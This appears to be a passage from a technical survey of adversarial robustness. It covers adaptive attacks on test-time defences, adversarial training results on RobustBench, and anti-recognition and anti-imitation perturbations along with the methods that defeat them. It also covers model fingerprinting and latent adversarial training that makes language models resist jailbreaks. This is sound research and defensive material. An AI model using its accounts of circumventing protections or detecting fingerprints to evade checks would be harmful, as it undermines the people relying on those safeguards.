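Five of the nine defences used an already robust network, and none of them improved it. Adaptive denoising kept a substantial gain over an undefended network, but several adversarially trained networks in the same table kept around 50% to 65% accuracy without any test-time defence and with far less computation.

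Anti-Adversary appears to make a model more robust without actually doing so. It makes the model more confident in its current answer but doesn't change that answer, so every adversarial example for the original model still works. The extra confidence only masks the gradient. An attack that used only the predicted class got the same 66.6% with and without the defence.

Wu and colleagues tested Hedge Defense against an attacker who knew about it. Their attack, which used BPDA, lowered accuracy only from 66.4% to 65.8%, but it didn't average over the defence's random starts. Croce and colleagues averaged over four random starts at each step and shortened the defence to five steps while computing the attack, then tested the resulting images on the full 20-step version. The last column below uses the better of this attack and the ordinary one for each image.

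| Network | No defence | Hedge Defense, unaware attacker | Hedge Defense, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | 63.0% | 65.9% | 61.0% |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 59.2% | 65.5% | 59.2% |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020 | 45.0% | 54.1% | 45.2% |

The original tests had also overstated the gain against attackers unaware of the defence. By default, AutoAttack returns the clean image when it fails, so most of the images that reached the defence were unaltered. When Croce and colleagues instead kept the highest-loss image from each failed attack, accuracy on the first network fell from 69.2% to 65.9%. They recommend this for any test that computes attacks on the undefended model, and they advise checking that an adaptive attack does more damage than an ordinary one.

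Xing and colleagues cite these findings but report no adaptive test of TTC. They assumed that the attacker knew CLIP's weights but not what the defender did to incoming images. An appendix describes an attack that would approximate the counter-attack by a single step and differentiate through it, but gives no results. Their comparison with adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP is uneven because the attacker knew everything about those systems. The best of them averaged 28.8% at 1/255, compared with 39.2% for TTC.

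Kim and Um ran an adaptive test in which the attack passed each image through MAC, including the random alterations and both counter-attacks, and used BPDA to get a gradient. MAC's average accuracy fell from 45.2% under ordinary PGD to 17.5%, so more than half of the gain disappeared. Some of the gain survived, since CLIP alone scored 0.0%.

TTC scored 2.4% in the same test and the prompt-adjusting defence scored 36.2%, but neither figure can be fairly compared with MAC's because the attack was designed for MAC. MAC's 17.5% is an upper bound, because the attack used one random start and the simplest form of BPDA, which Croce and colleagues warn can be weak against defences with many steps. They averaged 200 gradients per step to bring adaptive denoising down to 33.7%, and a similar effort might lower MAC's figure.

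## What do models gain from being attacked during training?

An ordinary CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard classifies 94.8% of clean test images correctly, but none under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on the 0–1 scale. In April 2026, the leaderboard's top network scored 93.7% on clean images and 73.7% under attack. Its robustness comes mainly from adversarial training, which attacks the training images before the network learns from them.

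### Minimising the worst-case loss

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ with the lowest average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues replaced each image's loss with the highest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Suppose one set of weights gives a loss of 0.1 on a clean image and 3.0 at the worst allowed perturbation, while another gives 0.4 and 0.9. The second set is better under adversarial training, which minimizes the worst-case loss instead of the clean-image loss that ordinary training minimizes.

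Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so PGD stands in for it. For their CIFAR-10 network, one training step went as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and move each one to a random point within 8 levels of the original, on the 0–255 scale.
2. Keep the weights fixed and run seven PGD steps of 2 levels each, raising the loss for the correct label.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, still with their correct labels, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
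4. Update the weights to lower that loss.

Each later pass over the data needs new perturbations, because the old ones were computed for weights that have since changed. The third step treats the perturbation as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the function is smooth and the maximum is exact. Neither condition holds here, but the loss under attack still fell steadily during training.

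The network has to be large because it must correctly classify every point in a box around each image, not just the image itself. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training could make them accurate. Trained against PGD, a CIFAR-10 network ten times wider than the standard one scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. With ordinary training, the same design scored 95.2% on clean images.

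### Eleven gradients instead of one

Ordinary training computes one gradient per image at each training step. Adversarial training with a ten-step attack computes eleven, ten with respect to the image and one with respect to the weights.

The amount of arithmetic rises by less than that. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured it in units of one forward pass. An ordinary training step takes about three units, because the backward pass needs twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. An attack step takes only two, because its backward pass doesn't compute gradients for the weights. Ten attack steps and a weight update therefore take about 23 units, nearly eight times as many as an ordinary step. Their training method also processes the clean images, which raises the total to 27 units, or nine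 times as many as an ordinary step.

### When one-step training collapses

Training on FGSM examples needs only two gradients per image, but it can fail completely. For example, a network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way resisted FGSM but had 0.0% accuracy under PGD. Researchers call this failure catastrophic overfitting.

FGSM gives the network only one perturbation of each image to learn from. The network can lower its training loss by becoming robust, or by changing the loss surface so that following the gradient at the clean image raises the loss only slightly. The earlier two-input example shows the second possibility, with FGSM reaching a loss of 0.3 when the highest loss within the budget was 1.7. Training on that FGSM example would not push the network to reduce the 1.7.

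With a small budget, the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM and PGD to find similar perturbations. The danger therefore grows with the budget, as *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) found on CIFAR-10:

| Training attack | Clean, ε = 4/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 4/255 | Clean, ε = 8/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 87.9% | 61.6% | 84.9% | 0.0% |
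| RS-FGSM | 86.6% | 54.9% | 80.1% | 35.8% |
| N-FGSM | 86.3% | 59.8% | 74.7% | 41.7% |
| ℓp-FGSM | 85.7% | 62.1% | 79.8% | 42.4% |

The collapsed network had the highest clean accuracy of the four at 8/255, so someone who tested the networks only on clean images and with FGSM would have chosen it. A short PGD test during training reveals the collapse.

The other three methods still take one gradient step. RS-FGSM starts from a random point within the budget, so the network can't adapt to a single perturbation. N-FGSM adds stronger noise and doesn't clip the result back to the budget. ℓp-FGSM adds no noise. When the gradient is concentrated in a few pixels, a sign step would still move every pixel by the full amount, so ℓp-FGSM moves the weakly influential pixels less. These methods reduce the risk but don't remove it. At a larger budget, RS-FGSM also collapsed to 0.0%, while N-FGSM kept 22.5%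 and ℓp-FGSM 25.9%.

*Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) gets the gradients for the image and the weights from the same backward pass, and reuses each batch several times. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) penalises the network when its gradient at an image differs from its gradient at a random nearby point, which directly discourages the bending. RobustBench lists their accuracy under AutoAttack as 41.5% and 43.9%, close to the 44.0% of Mądry and colleagues' network but far below that of the best current models.

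### From 44% to 74%

The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results on RobustBench at 8/255. The two numbers in a WideResNet's name give its depth and width.

| Year | Method | Network | Extra images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| 2020 | *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* | WideResNet-70-16 | none | 85.3% | 57.1% |
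| 2020 | the same | WideResNet-70-16 | other photographs | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million generated | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 2023 | *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.7% | 73.7% |

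TRADES changed the loss. Its inventors divided a model's errors under attack into two kinds: images it gets wrong anyway, and images it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. For the TRADES network in the table, these are about 15% and 32% of the test images. The loss has a term for each kind:

$$L(f(x),\, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D\big(f(x),\, f(x+\delta)\big)$$

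The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. In the second term, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the attack changes the model's probabilities.

Suppose a two-class model assigns the correct class a probability of 90% on the clean image and 60% under attack. Its TRADES loss is 0.33 with β = 1 and 1.24 with β = 5. A model that assigns 60% in both cases has a loss of 0.51 for any β. This less confident but more consistent model has the higher loss at β = 1 and the lower loss at β = 5. The training loss of Mądry and colleagues depends only on the attacked image, so it is the same for both models.

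The nine-point gain in the table probably overstates how much the new loss contributes. Adversarially trained networks suffer from robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack on new images peaks and then falls as training continues. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a ResNet-18's accuracy under attack peaked just after the first cut in its learning rate, at the 100th pass over the data. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) used plain PGD training, stopped it early, and reached 53.4% with a somewhat larger network than TRADES used. TRADES can also mask gradients under some settings, according to work that Talluri cites.

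Extra data brought a clearer improvement. The two 2020 networks in the table have the same architecture, but the one also trained on outside photographs scored 8.7 points higher under attack and 5.8 points higher on clean images. Researchers then replaced these photographs with generated images. In 2023, half as many images from a better generator gave better results than in 2021. This suggests that image quality matters as well as quantity, although other details of the training also changed.

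*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of generated data more directly by training the same vision transformer on different mixtures of real and generated images. With only real CIFAR-10 images, the transformer scored 77.2% on clean images and 56.9% under 40-step PGD. With 90% generated images, it scored 94.4% and 73.8%. Transformers need a lot of data, so the effect may be smaller for other networks.

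A larger version with longer training reached 95.8% on clean images and 75.0% under AutoAttack. Both figures are higher than those of the top network on RobustBench. In April 2026, RobustBench did not list this model. It did list a network with 75.3% under AutoAttack, made by adding an operation called MeanSparse to the 73.7% network. An adaptive attack lowered that network's accuracy to 73.1%, so there is no good evidence that MeanSparse made it more robust.

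Progress on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, has been slower. The best network on RobustBench scores 75.2% on clean images and 42.7% under attack at the same budget.

### Would more scale solve the problem?

Bartoldson and colleagues trained more than 200 combinations of models and datasets to measure how robustness improves with scale. With N weights and D training images, they fitted the loss as

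$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

where A, B, E, a and b are constants for images of a given quality. Larger networks reduce the first term and more images reduce the second, but neither reduces E. Better generated images lower E, and the value of B also depends on their quality. With realistic images, the most efficient plan is to increase N and D at nearly the same rate. A hundred times more computation should go into a network about nine times larger and about 11 times more images.

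By this rule, the best earlier network, with 267 million weights, was too large for its computing budget. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same amount of computation, beat it by about one point. The same analysis led to the 73.7% network.

Their fit also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest AI chips of 2024. Their best network used over 10²¹ operations, so the forecast extends the fitted curve by almost nine orders of magnitude and may be badly wrong.

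Part of the limit may come from the test itself. Three members of the team tried to label the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong, and their accuracy averaged about 64%. If people labeled all the remaining images correctly, human accuracy on the whole test would be 90.5%. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because the picture no longer clearly showed its original class. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people made the same wrong guess. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.5%.

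The close match between 90.5% and the predicted limit is suggestive, but three raters from the research team are a small and unusual sample, and they mislabelled some of the clean versions of these tiny pictures. The study still gives a good reason not to expect 100% at this budget.

### Protection against other norms

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of perturbations it uses. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attack change every value in an image by up to 0.031. An ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.5 can change 16 values by 0.125 each, four times the limit used in training. This helps explain why the CIFAR-10 model that ranked first under ℓ∞ in tests by Scionis and colleagues ranked far lower under the other norms.

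A network's architecture can make it slightly more robust to attacks it was not trained against. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained networks against ℓ∞ attacks. Processing the image first with a few convolutional layers, instead of cutting it directly into patches, made the networks more robust to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks.

### The cost on clean images

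Papers on robust models seldom report how accurate the same network would have been with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (July 2026) supplies this comparison for 186 models from RobustBench. The fifth column uses only models for which it found the published accuracy of an ordinarily trained network with exactly the same architecture.

| Test | Models | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Gap to the same architecture | Gap to the best ordinary model |
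|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points | 12.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 points | 7.7 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points | 29.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 17.9 points |

The last column makes the accuracy lost to adversarial training look larger than it is, because the best ordinary models also have better architectures and were often trained on huge outside image collections. The same-architecture column is fairer, but it covers only ten of the CIFAR-100 models and nine of the CIFAR-10 models under ℓ2. The ordinary models' accuracies also come from different papers and code libraries, which used different training methods.

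These averages include many old models. Between 2020 and 2024, the average clean accuracy of new robust models rose from 84.6% to 91.4% on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, and from 60.3% to 77.4% on ImageNet. The loss of clean accuracy has shrunk, but on ImageNet it is still large enough to matter to anyone who expects few attacks.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued that a model may have to give up some accuracy to become robust. They constructed a two-class problem with one strong feature and many weak ones. Suppose the strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Each of 10,000 weak features is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted by 0.03 towards the label. Averaging the weak features gives the right answer 99.9% of the time. But if an attacker shifts every feature by 0.06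 away from the label, the average is almost always wrong. The strong feature still works because the shift is too small to change its sign. A model that relies only on the strong feature therefore stays 95% accurate under attack, but gives up the 99.9% accuracy it could have had on unaltered data.

They proved that no classifier can escape this choice on such data. If the strong feature is right with probability p and a classifier's clean error is at most δ, its robust accuracy is at most

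$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data has at most 19% robust accuracy. More training data can't raise this limit.

The proof applies to photographs only if their robust features are also too unreliable to give full accuracy. The relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues show that networks use fragile features that help on ordinary images, so giving them up could lower accuracy. But people recognise most photographs accurately and usually ignore small perturbations, which suggests that robust features contain nearly enough information for full accuracy when the perturbations allowed are small.

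*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) argues that the usual training objective is at fault because it requires a model's probabilities to stay constant throughout the budget, even where the true probabilities change. On RobustBench, the paper's WideResNet-28-10 scores 88.6% on clean images and 61.0% under attack, compared with 87.3% and 60.7% for an earlier network with the same architecture and the same number of generated images. The paper's definition of robustness may have helped, but the improvement is small.

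Extra data raised both clean and robust accuracy in the comparisons above, which is the strongest evidence against a large inherent trade-off between them. Wu and colleagues also found that raising β in TRADES from 3 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 94.4% to 93.1% and robust accuracy from 71.3% to 70.7%. A poor setting can therefore reduce clean accuracy without improving robustness.

Some trade-off remains among the best models. MixedNUTS, which combines an ordinary network with a robust one, scores 95.2% on clean images and 69.7% under attack on RobustBench. Single networks trained with as many generated images score about 93.3% and 71%. Much of the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 evidently came from too little data, but measuring the rest fairly would require an ordinary network trained on the same generated images, and *VanillaBench* doesn't include one.

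### Adversarial examples that raise ordinary accuracy

*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019) introduced AdvProp, which uses adversarial training to improve accuracy on clean images. The paper suggested that earlier attempts had failed because clean and attacked images have different statistics inside the network. Many convolutional networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each feature by its mean and spread across a batch of images. AdvProp trains on both kinds of image with separate normalisation layers for each, and after training uses only the layers for clean images. It raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a strong convolutional network of the time, by 0.7 percentage points.

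*RobustART* (2021) tried weak adversarial training on ImageNet, with a budget of only 0.5/255. This training raised clean accuracy for transformers and MLP-Mixers, another patch-based design, but lowered it for convolutional networks. Normalisation could explain the difference from AdvProp, since transformers normally rescale each image separately and so don't mix the statistics of clean and adversarial images. The benefit also depends on the rest of the training. *RobustART* suggests that when training already distorts images heavily, adversarial versions can become too hard for a transformer to fit.

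### From pixels to activations

An attack during training can also change a network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) did this with image classifiers, and its CIFAR-10 network has 49.1% robust accuracy on RobustBench. Casper, Schulze and colleagues extended the idea to language models in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024). It suits these models because their activations can change by small amounts, while words can't. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues pushed a model's activations towards a harmful answer while training it to refuse anyway. This made the model more resistant to jailbreaks and took far less computation than a strong earlier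 method.

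## What else are these perturbations used for?

Adversarial training changes a model by altering the pictures it learns from. The owner of a picture can similarly affect someone else's model by altering the picture before it is downloaded and used for training. Gradient steps like those of PGD also help companies recognise copies of their models, speed up mathematical proofs about networks, and show people what a classifier has learned.

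### Hiding a face from recognition systems

Fawkes, a free program from the University of Chicago, adds faint changes called cloaks to people's photos before they post them. It exploits the way face recognition systems work. Such a system turns each photo into a list of numbers, its features, and looks for stored photos with similar features. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, compute the cloak by choosing a photo x_T of someone whose features are very different from the user's and solving

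$$\min_\delta\; \|\Phi(x_T) - \Phi(x+\delta)\|_2 \quad \text{subject to } d(x,\, x+\delta) < \rho$$

Here Φ is a network that computes features, and d is DSSIM, a measure of how different two pictures look to people. The limit ρ was 0.007, and the optimiser ran for 1,000 steps.

Suppose each photo had only two features. Alice's ordinary photos lie near (0, 0), her cloaked photos near (10, 10) and Bob's photos near (2, 1). A system that has collected only cloaked photos of Alice associates her with (10, 10). A new street-camera photo of her lands near (0, 0), about 2.2 from Bob and 14.1 from the stored Alice, so the system identifies her as Bob. This works only if the system includes someone like Bob, whose photos lie closer to Alice's ordinary photos than her cloaked ones do. In one test, protection succeeded 68% of the time when the system included two people and more than 99% when it included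 more than six.

Shan and colleagues also tried Fawkes on three commercial services. They uploaded 50 cloaked photos of a team member, then asked each service to identify 32 ordinary photos of the same person. The table gives the share of these ordinary photos that each service failed to identify.

| Service | No cloak | Ordinary cloak | Stronger cloak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 0% | 100% | 100% |
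| Amazon Rekognition | 0% | 34% | 100% |
| Face++ | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The stronger cloaks were computed on an adversarially trained network, whose perturbations transfer better. The perfect scores are impressive but come from photos of a single person.

### Why a published photo is hard to protect

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) objected in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that the user has to commit to a cloak first. Once someone has downloaded a photo, its cloak can't change, but whoever holds the photo can switch to any later model. An attacker facing a finished classifier has the advantage of going second, because the defender has already committed to a model.

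They tested this on photos of 530 celebrities and averaged the results across 20 protected users. Version 1.0 of Fawkes, released in April 2021, caused a 100% error rate on the network it was designed to fool. It failed against MagFace, a newer face network, and against a version of CLIP that they had adapted to faces. MagFace and the original CLIP both came out before version 1.0, so the result mainly shows that its cloaks transferred poorly to other networks, although they present it as evidence that better models undo old cloaks.

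Their test on ImageNet classifiers is better evidence that perturbations become less effective against newer models. They used PGD to jointly attack four leading models from around 2015. The resulting images fooled other models of that period but had almost no effect on much later ones.

Upgrading Fawkes doesn't restore protection. When half of a user's photos were cloaked with the original Fawkes and half with version 1.0, the network that version 1.0 had fooled every time was wrong only 6% of the time. A single uncloaked photo also weakened the protection considerably. A company that knows about the cloaks can also prepare for them. One standard network failed to recognise protected users 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for unprotected users. After Radiya-Dixit and colleagues adapted the network, it recognised protected users as reliably as unprotected ones.

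Shan and colleagues had acknowledged that a company with many uncloaked photos of a user could make Fawkes less effective, and they advised users to limit such photos online. They had also reported more than 80% protection when half of a user's photos were uncloaked, but this required a fake extra identity online. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues concluded that only legislation could protect people, since most already have ordinary photos online that a company can match against new ones. Their argument is weaker for people with few photos online. A cloak could still help them against a company that uses an older model, but they can't check which model it uses.

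### Disturbing an image generator

In generators such as Stable Diffusion, an encoder E compresses a picture into a shorter list of numbers, called its latent representation. A second network, the denoiser, produces new representations, and a decoder turns them into pictures. People who want to imitate an artist can fine-tune a generator on a few of the artist's works.

Glaze and Mist, two tools for artists, perturb each picture so that its representation decodes to a different style. The basic objective is the one Fawkes uses, with the encoder in place of the face network:

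$$\min_\delta\; \|E(x+\delta) - E(x_T)\|$$

where x_T is now a picture in another style. A generator fine-tuned on the perturbed pictures should then learn the wrong style.

*Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023) introduced PhotoGuard, which protects photos from editing. It is meant to stop someone from using an image generator to place a person from a photo in a false scene. One version pushes the photo's latent representation towards that of an unrelated image, such as a plain grey one. Another, which takes more computation, runs PGD through the editing process so that the edited picture comes out wrong.

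Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested the protection tools Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth on the work of ten artists. They fine-tuned a generator on 18 protected pictures by each artist and made new pictures from ten prompts. Five people compared each result with an imitation based on unprotected art, judging style and quality separately. They would prefer the imitation based on protected art 50% of the time if the protection made no difference, and close to 0% of the time if it worked perfectly.

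The median was above 40% for all three tools with the most effective of four ways around the protection. Glaze did poorly even when nobody tried to get around it. With an ordinary fine-tuning program instead of the one its developers had used, people preferred the imitation based on protected art about 30% of the time, while the developers' own results had implied 10% at most.

A rate just above 40% means the protection still made imitations slightly worse on average, and some artists kept much more protection than others. But artists can't tell beforehand how well it will work for them, so Hönig and colleagues' warning about a false sense of security is fair. The judges were online workers, not artists, because most of the artists the researchers approached were reluctant to take part. Artists might notice differences that these judges missed, though the judges may be more like the people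 who buy the pictures.

The developers of Glaze responded with version 2.1, designed to resist the methods in the study. It can protect new pictures, but other people still have copies of older ones with the weaker protection. In 2025, *LightShed* reported detecting pictures protected by Nightshade, a related tool from the Glaze team, with 99.98% accuracy and removing much of the protection. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of adversarial attacks as threats and defences, still lists protection against style transfer as a major research gap.

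Salman and colleagues proposed instead that the companies that make generators provide the protection and build later models so that old perturbations keep working. This would remove the disadvantage of moving first, but only for generators whose makers cooperate. It wouldn't stop someone who runs a freely available model on their own computer.

### Recognising a copied model

A company that suspects a competitor of using a copy of its classifier may be able to send pictures to the competitor's system and see the labels, but not inspect the weights. Pictures near a decision boundary can help it detect a copy, because independently trained models place their boundaries differently. Ordinary pictures help little, since any two good classifiers agree on most of them.

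IPGuard, introduced by Cao, Jia and Gong (2019), in *IPGuard*, makes such pictures with gradient descent. For two chosen classes i and j with logits Z_i and Z_j, it minimises

$$\max(0,\; Z_i - Z_j + k) + \max\big(0,\; \max_{t \neq i,j} Z_t - Z_i\big)$$

Suppose k = 5 and the logits are 8 for class i, 3 for class j and 2 for the best of the rest. The first term is 10 and the second is 0. The attack changes the picture until class j leads class i by at least 5 and no other class is ahead of i, which makes the sum zero. A larger k puts the picture further past the boundary. A modified copy of the model is then more likely to give the picture the same label as the original does, but so is an unrelated model.

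The fingerprint is a set of 100 pictures and the labels the original model gives them. The match rate is the share of those labels that a suspected model repeats. Cao and colleagues tested 15 altered copies of a CIFAR-10 network and 80 independently trained models, 50 of them with the original's architecture. They also made fingerprints with three of the older attacks.

| Method | Match rate, altered copies | Match rate, independent models | Time for 100 pictures |
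|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.74–0.92 | 0.02–0.78 | 5 seconds |
| BIM | 0.09–0.99 | 0.00–0.03 | 11 seconds |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 | 0.70–1.00 | 0.00–0.07 | 5.6 hours |
| IPGuard | 0.71–1.00 | 0.00–0.09 | 38 seconds |

FGSM images make a poor fingerprint for a model because unrelated models often give them the same wrong label. BIM images are more specific to the original model, but they no longer identify it after some alterations. IPGuard distinguishes altered copies of the model from unrelated models about as well as Carlini–Wagner and takes far less time, partly because it doesn't try to keep the perturbation small.

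All the fine-tuned copies matched IPGuard's fingerprint perfectly. The lowest matching rate among the copies, 0.71, came from one that had lost seven-sixteenths of the filters in the affected layers. Any threshold between 0.09 and 0.71 would have classified all 95 models correctly. Even if the 80 unrelated models are a fair sample of those an owner might accuse, finding no false matches among them is compatible with a true false-match rate of up to about 4%.

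### Copies trained on the original's answers

Someone can also copy a model without access to its weights, by collecting its answers and training a new network on them. Cao and colleagues didn't test IPGuard on such copies. *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum, 2019) reports that IPGuard's average match rate was 17.6% for these copies, almost the same as the 16.3% for independent models.

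They looked instead for adversarial examples that transfer to copies but not to other models, and called them conferrable. If a share S of copies and a share R of independent models give an example the chosen wrong label, its conferrability is

$$S\,(1 - R)$$

To run the search, the researchers trained 18 copies and 18 independent networks. They combined the outputs of both groups into a differentiable version of this score, then raised it with gradient steps while limiting the size of the perturbation.

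With a budget of 0.01 on the 0–1 scale, new copies gave the chosen label 85% of the time and new independent models 42% of the time, for a score of 0.85 × (1 − 0.42), or about 0.49. At a budget of 0.15, the rates were 98% and 75%, and the score fell to about 0.24. Larger perturbations transfer more often to independent models, which helps an attacker but makes a fingerprint worse at distinguishing copies from those models.

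In a small test, the method separated copies from independent models perfectly, with an AUROC of 100%, compared with 63% for IPGuard. The fingerprint also survived fine-tuning, but not adversarial training from scratch, which reduced the match rate to 15% at a budget of 0.025. The 42% match rate for independent models is also uncomfortably high. Lukas and colleagues attribute it partly to similar classes, since a model that mislabels a cat is more likely to label it "dog" than "truck".

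*IrisFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, with 120 altered copies and 120 independent models, which suggests the earlier results were optimistic. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, IPGuard's AUROC was only 67.5%, compared with 89.3% for IrisFP. IrisFP places each picture near the point where all the decision boundaries meet, makes several variants of it, and keeps the sets that best separate copies from independent models in a small practice group. Even with this method, a random independent model would match the fingerprint better than a random copy about one time in nine.

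Results depended heavily on how the copy had been altered. Another method, ADV-TRA, had an AUROC of 100% for fine-tuned copies but 2.5% for adversarially trained ones, so the adversarially trained copies nearly always matched the fingerprint less well than independent models did. A low match rate is therefore weak evidence that a model is original.

A high match rate can also be misleading. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) points out that a dishonest accuser can choose adversarial examples that transfer widely. Independent models will then match the fingerprint, and their owners will appear to have stolen the accuser's model. *FIT-Print* (2025) proposes a fingerprint designed to resist such claims. A court or arbitrator would be wise to test any fingerprint on independent models that the accuser did not choose.

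A related use is checking that a hosting company hasn't altered a model it runs for someone else. Here the owner wants pictures whose labels change after even a small alteration. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, proved that this sensitivity helps to give the pictures away. If alterations change the labels of test pictures more often than those of ordinary pictures, by a difference of Δ, then some detector can tell the two kinds apart with a balanced accuracy of at least

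$$\frac{1+\Delta}{2}$$

Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rates for the two kinds of picture. For the most sensitive of five methods, Δ was 0.423, which guarantees a balanced accuracy of about 71%. Detectors built for a known method did much better, with average AUROCs between 98.9% and 100%. A dishonest host could use such a detector to answer the test pictures with the original model and everything else with the altered one. Against such a host, all five methods needed more queries than ordinary pictures would.

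### Looking for a counterexample before a proof

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a statement about a network, for example that no perturbation within ε changes a given image's label. A proof has to cover infinitely many perturbations, but one adversarial example disproves the statement, and anyone can check it with a single forward pass.

Proving that a classifier is robust can take a long time, because a verifier may have to consider two cases for each ReLU unit, and thirty units give about a billion combinations. Verifiers therefore often run PGD first and attempt a proof only if PGD finds no adversarial example. One such verifier is α,β-CROWN, which has won the field's annual competition several times.

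Suppose a verifier has to prove that the two-input loss from earlier, x₁ + x₂(0.3 − x₁), never exceeds 1.6 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The iterative attack reaches a loss of 1.7 at (1, −1), so the statement is false and the verifier can stop.

Now suppose the limit is 1.8. The attack finds nothing above 1.7, so the verifier has to calculate an upper bound. The first term is at most 1. The value in brackets lies between −0.7 and 1.3, so the second term is at most 1.3 and the total is at most 2.3. This is too loose to prove the statement, so the verifier splits the problem in two:

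- If x₁ is between 0 and 1, the first term is at most 1 and the second at most 0.7, for a total of 1.7.
- If x₁ is between −1 and 0, the first term is at most 0 and the second at most 1.3, for a total of 1.3.

Both totals are below 1.8, which completes the proof. The proof does not depend on the failed attack. FGSM alone, which reaches 0.3 on this problem, would also have found no violation of the 1.6 limit, although one exists. But when a strong attack fails, that suggests a proof may be worth attempting, and no valid bound can be lower than the highest loss the attack finds.

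Some images remain undecided because the attack finds no counterexample and the verifier finds no proof. An example is the 64 MNIST images between Croce and Hein's attack result and the proven minimum.

Attacks are also a useful test of the verifier, because a long computer-generated proof is much harder to check than an adversarial image. If PGD finds an adversarial example for an image that the verifier has declared safe, and the example works on the actual network, then the proof or the software contains an error.

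### Why attacks on robust models produce recognisable pictures

PGD can change an ordinary classifier's prediction from "dog" to "cat" with a perturbation that looks like noise. If the classifier has been adversarially trained and the perturbation budget is larger, the same steps tend to produce features that people recognise, such as a cat's ears and eyes.

A linear model shows how training could cause this. Let the score be the sum of wᵢxᵢ, let the label y be +1 or −1, and let μᵢ be the average of y·xᵢ, which measures how well feature i agrees with the label. If an attacker can shift every feature by ε, the average margin by which the score favours the correct label is

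$$\sum_i \big(\mu_i w_i - \epsilon\,|w_i|\big)$$

In the example from Tsipras and colleagues in the previous section, the strong feature matches the label 95% of the time, so its μ is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. Each of the 10,000 weak features has a μ of 0.03, and the attacker can shift features by 0.06. Under attack, a weight of 1 on the strong feature adds 0.84 to the margin, while the same weight on a weak feature subtracts 0.03. Robust training therefore favors reducing the weak feature's weight to zero, whereas ordinary training doesn't, because every weak feature helps on clean data.

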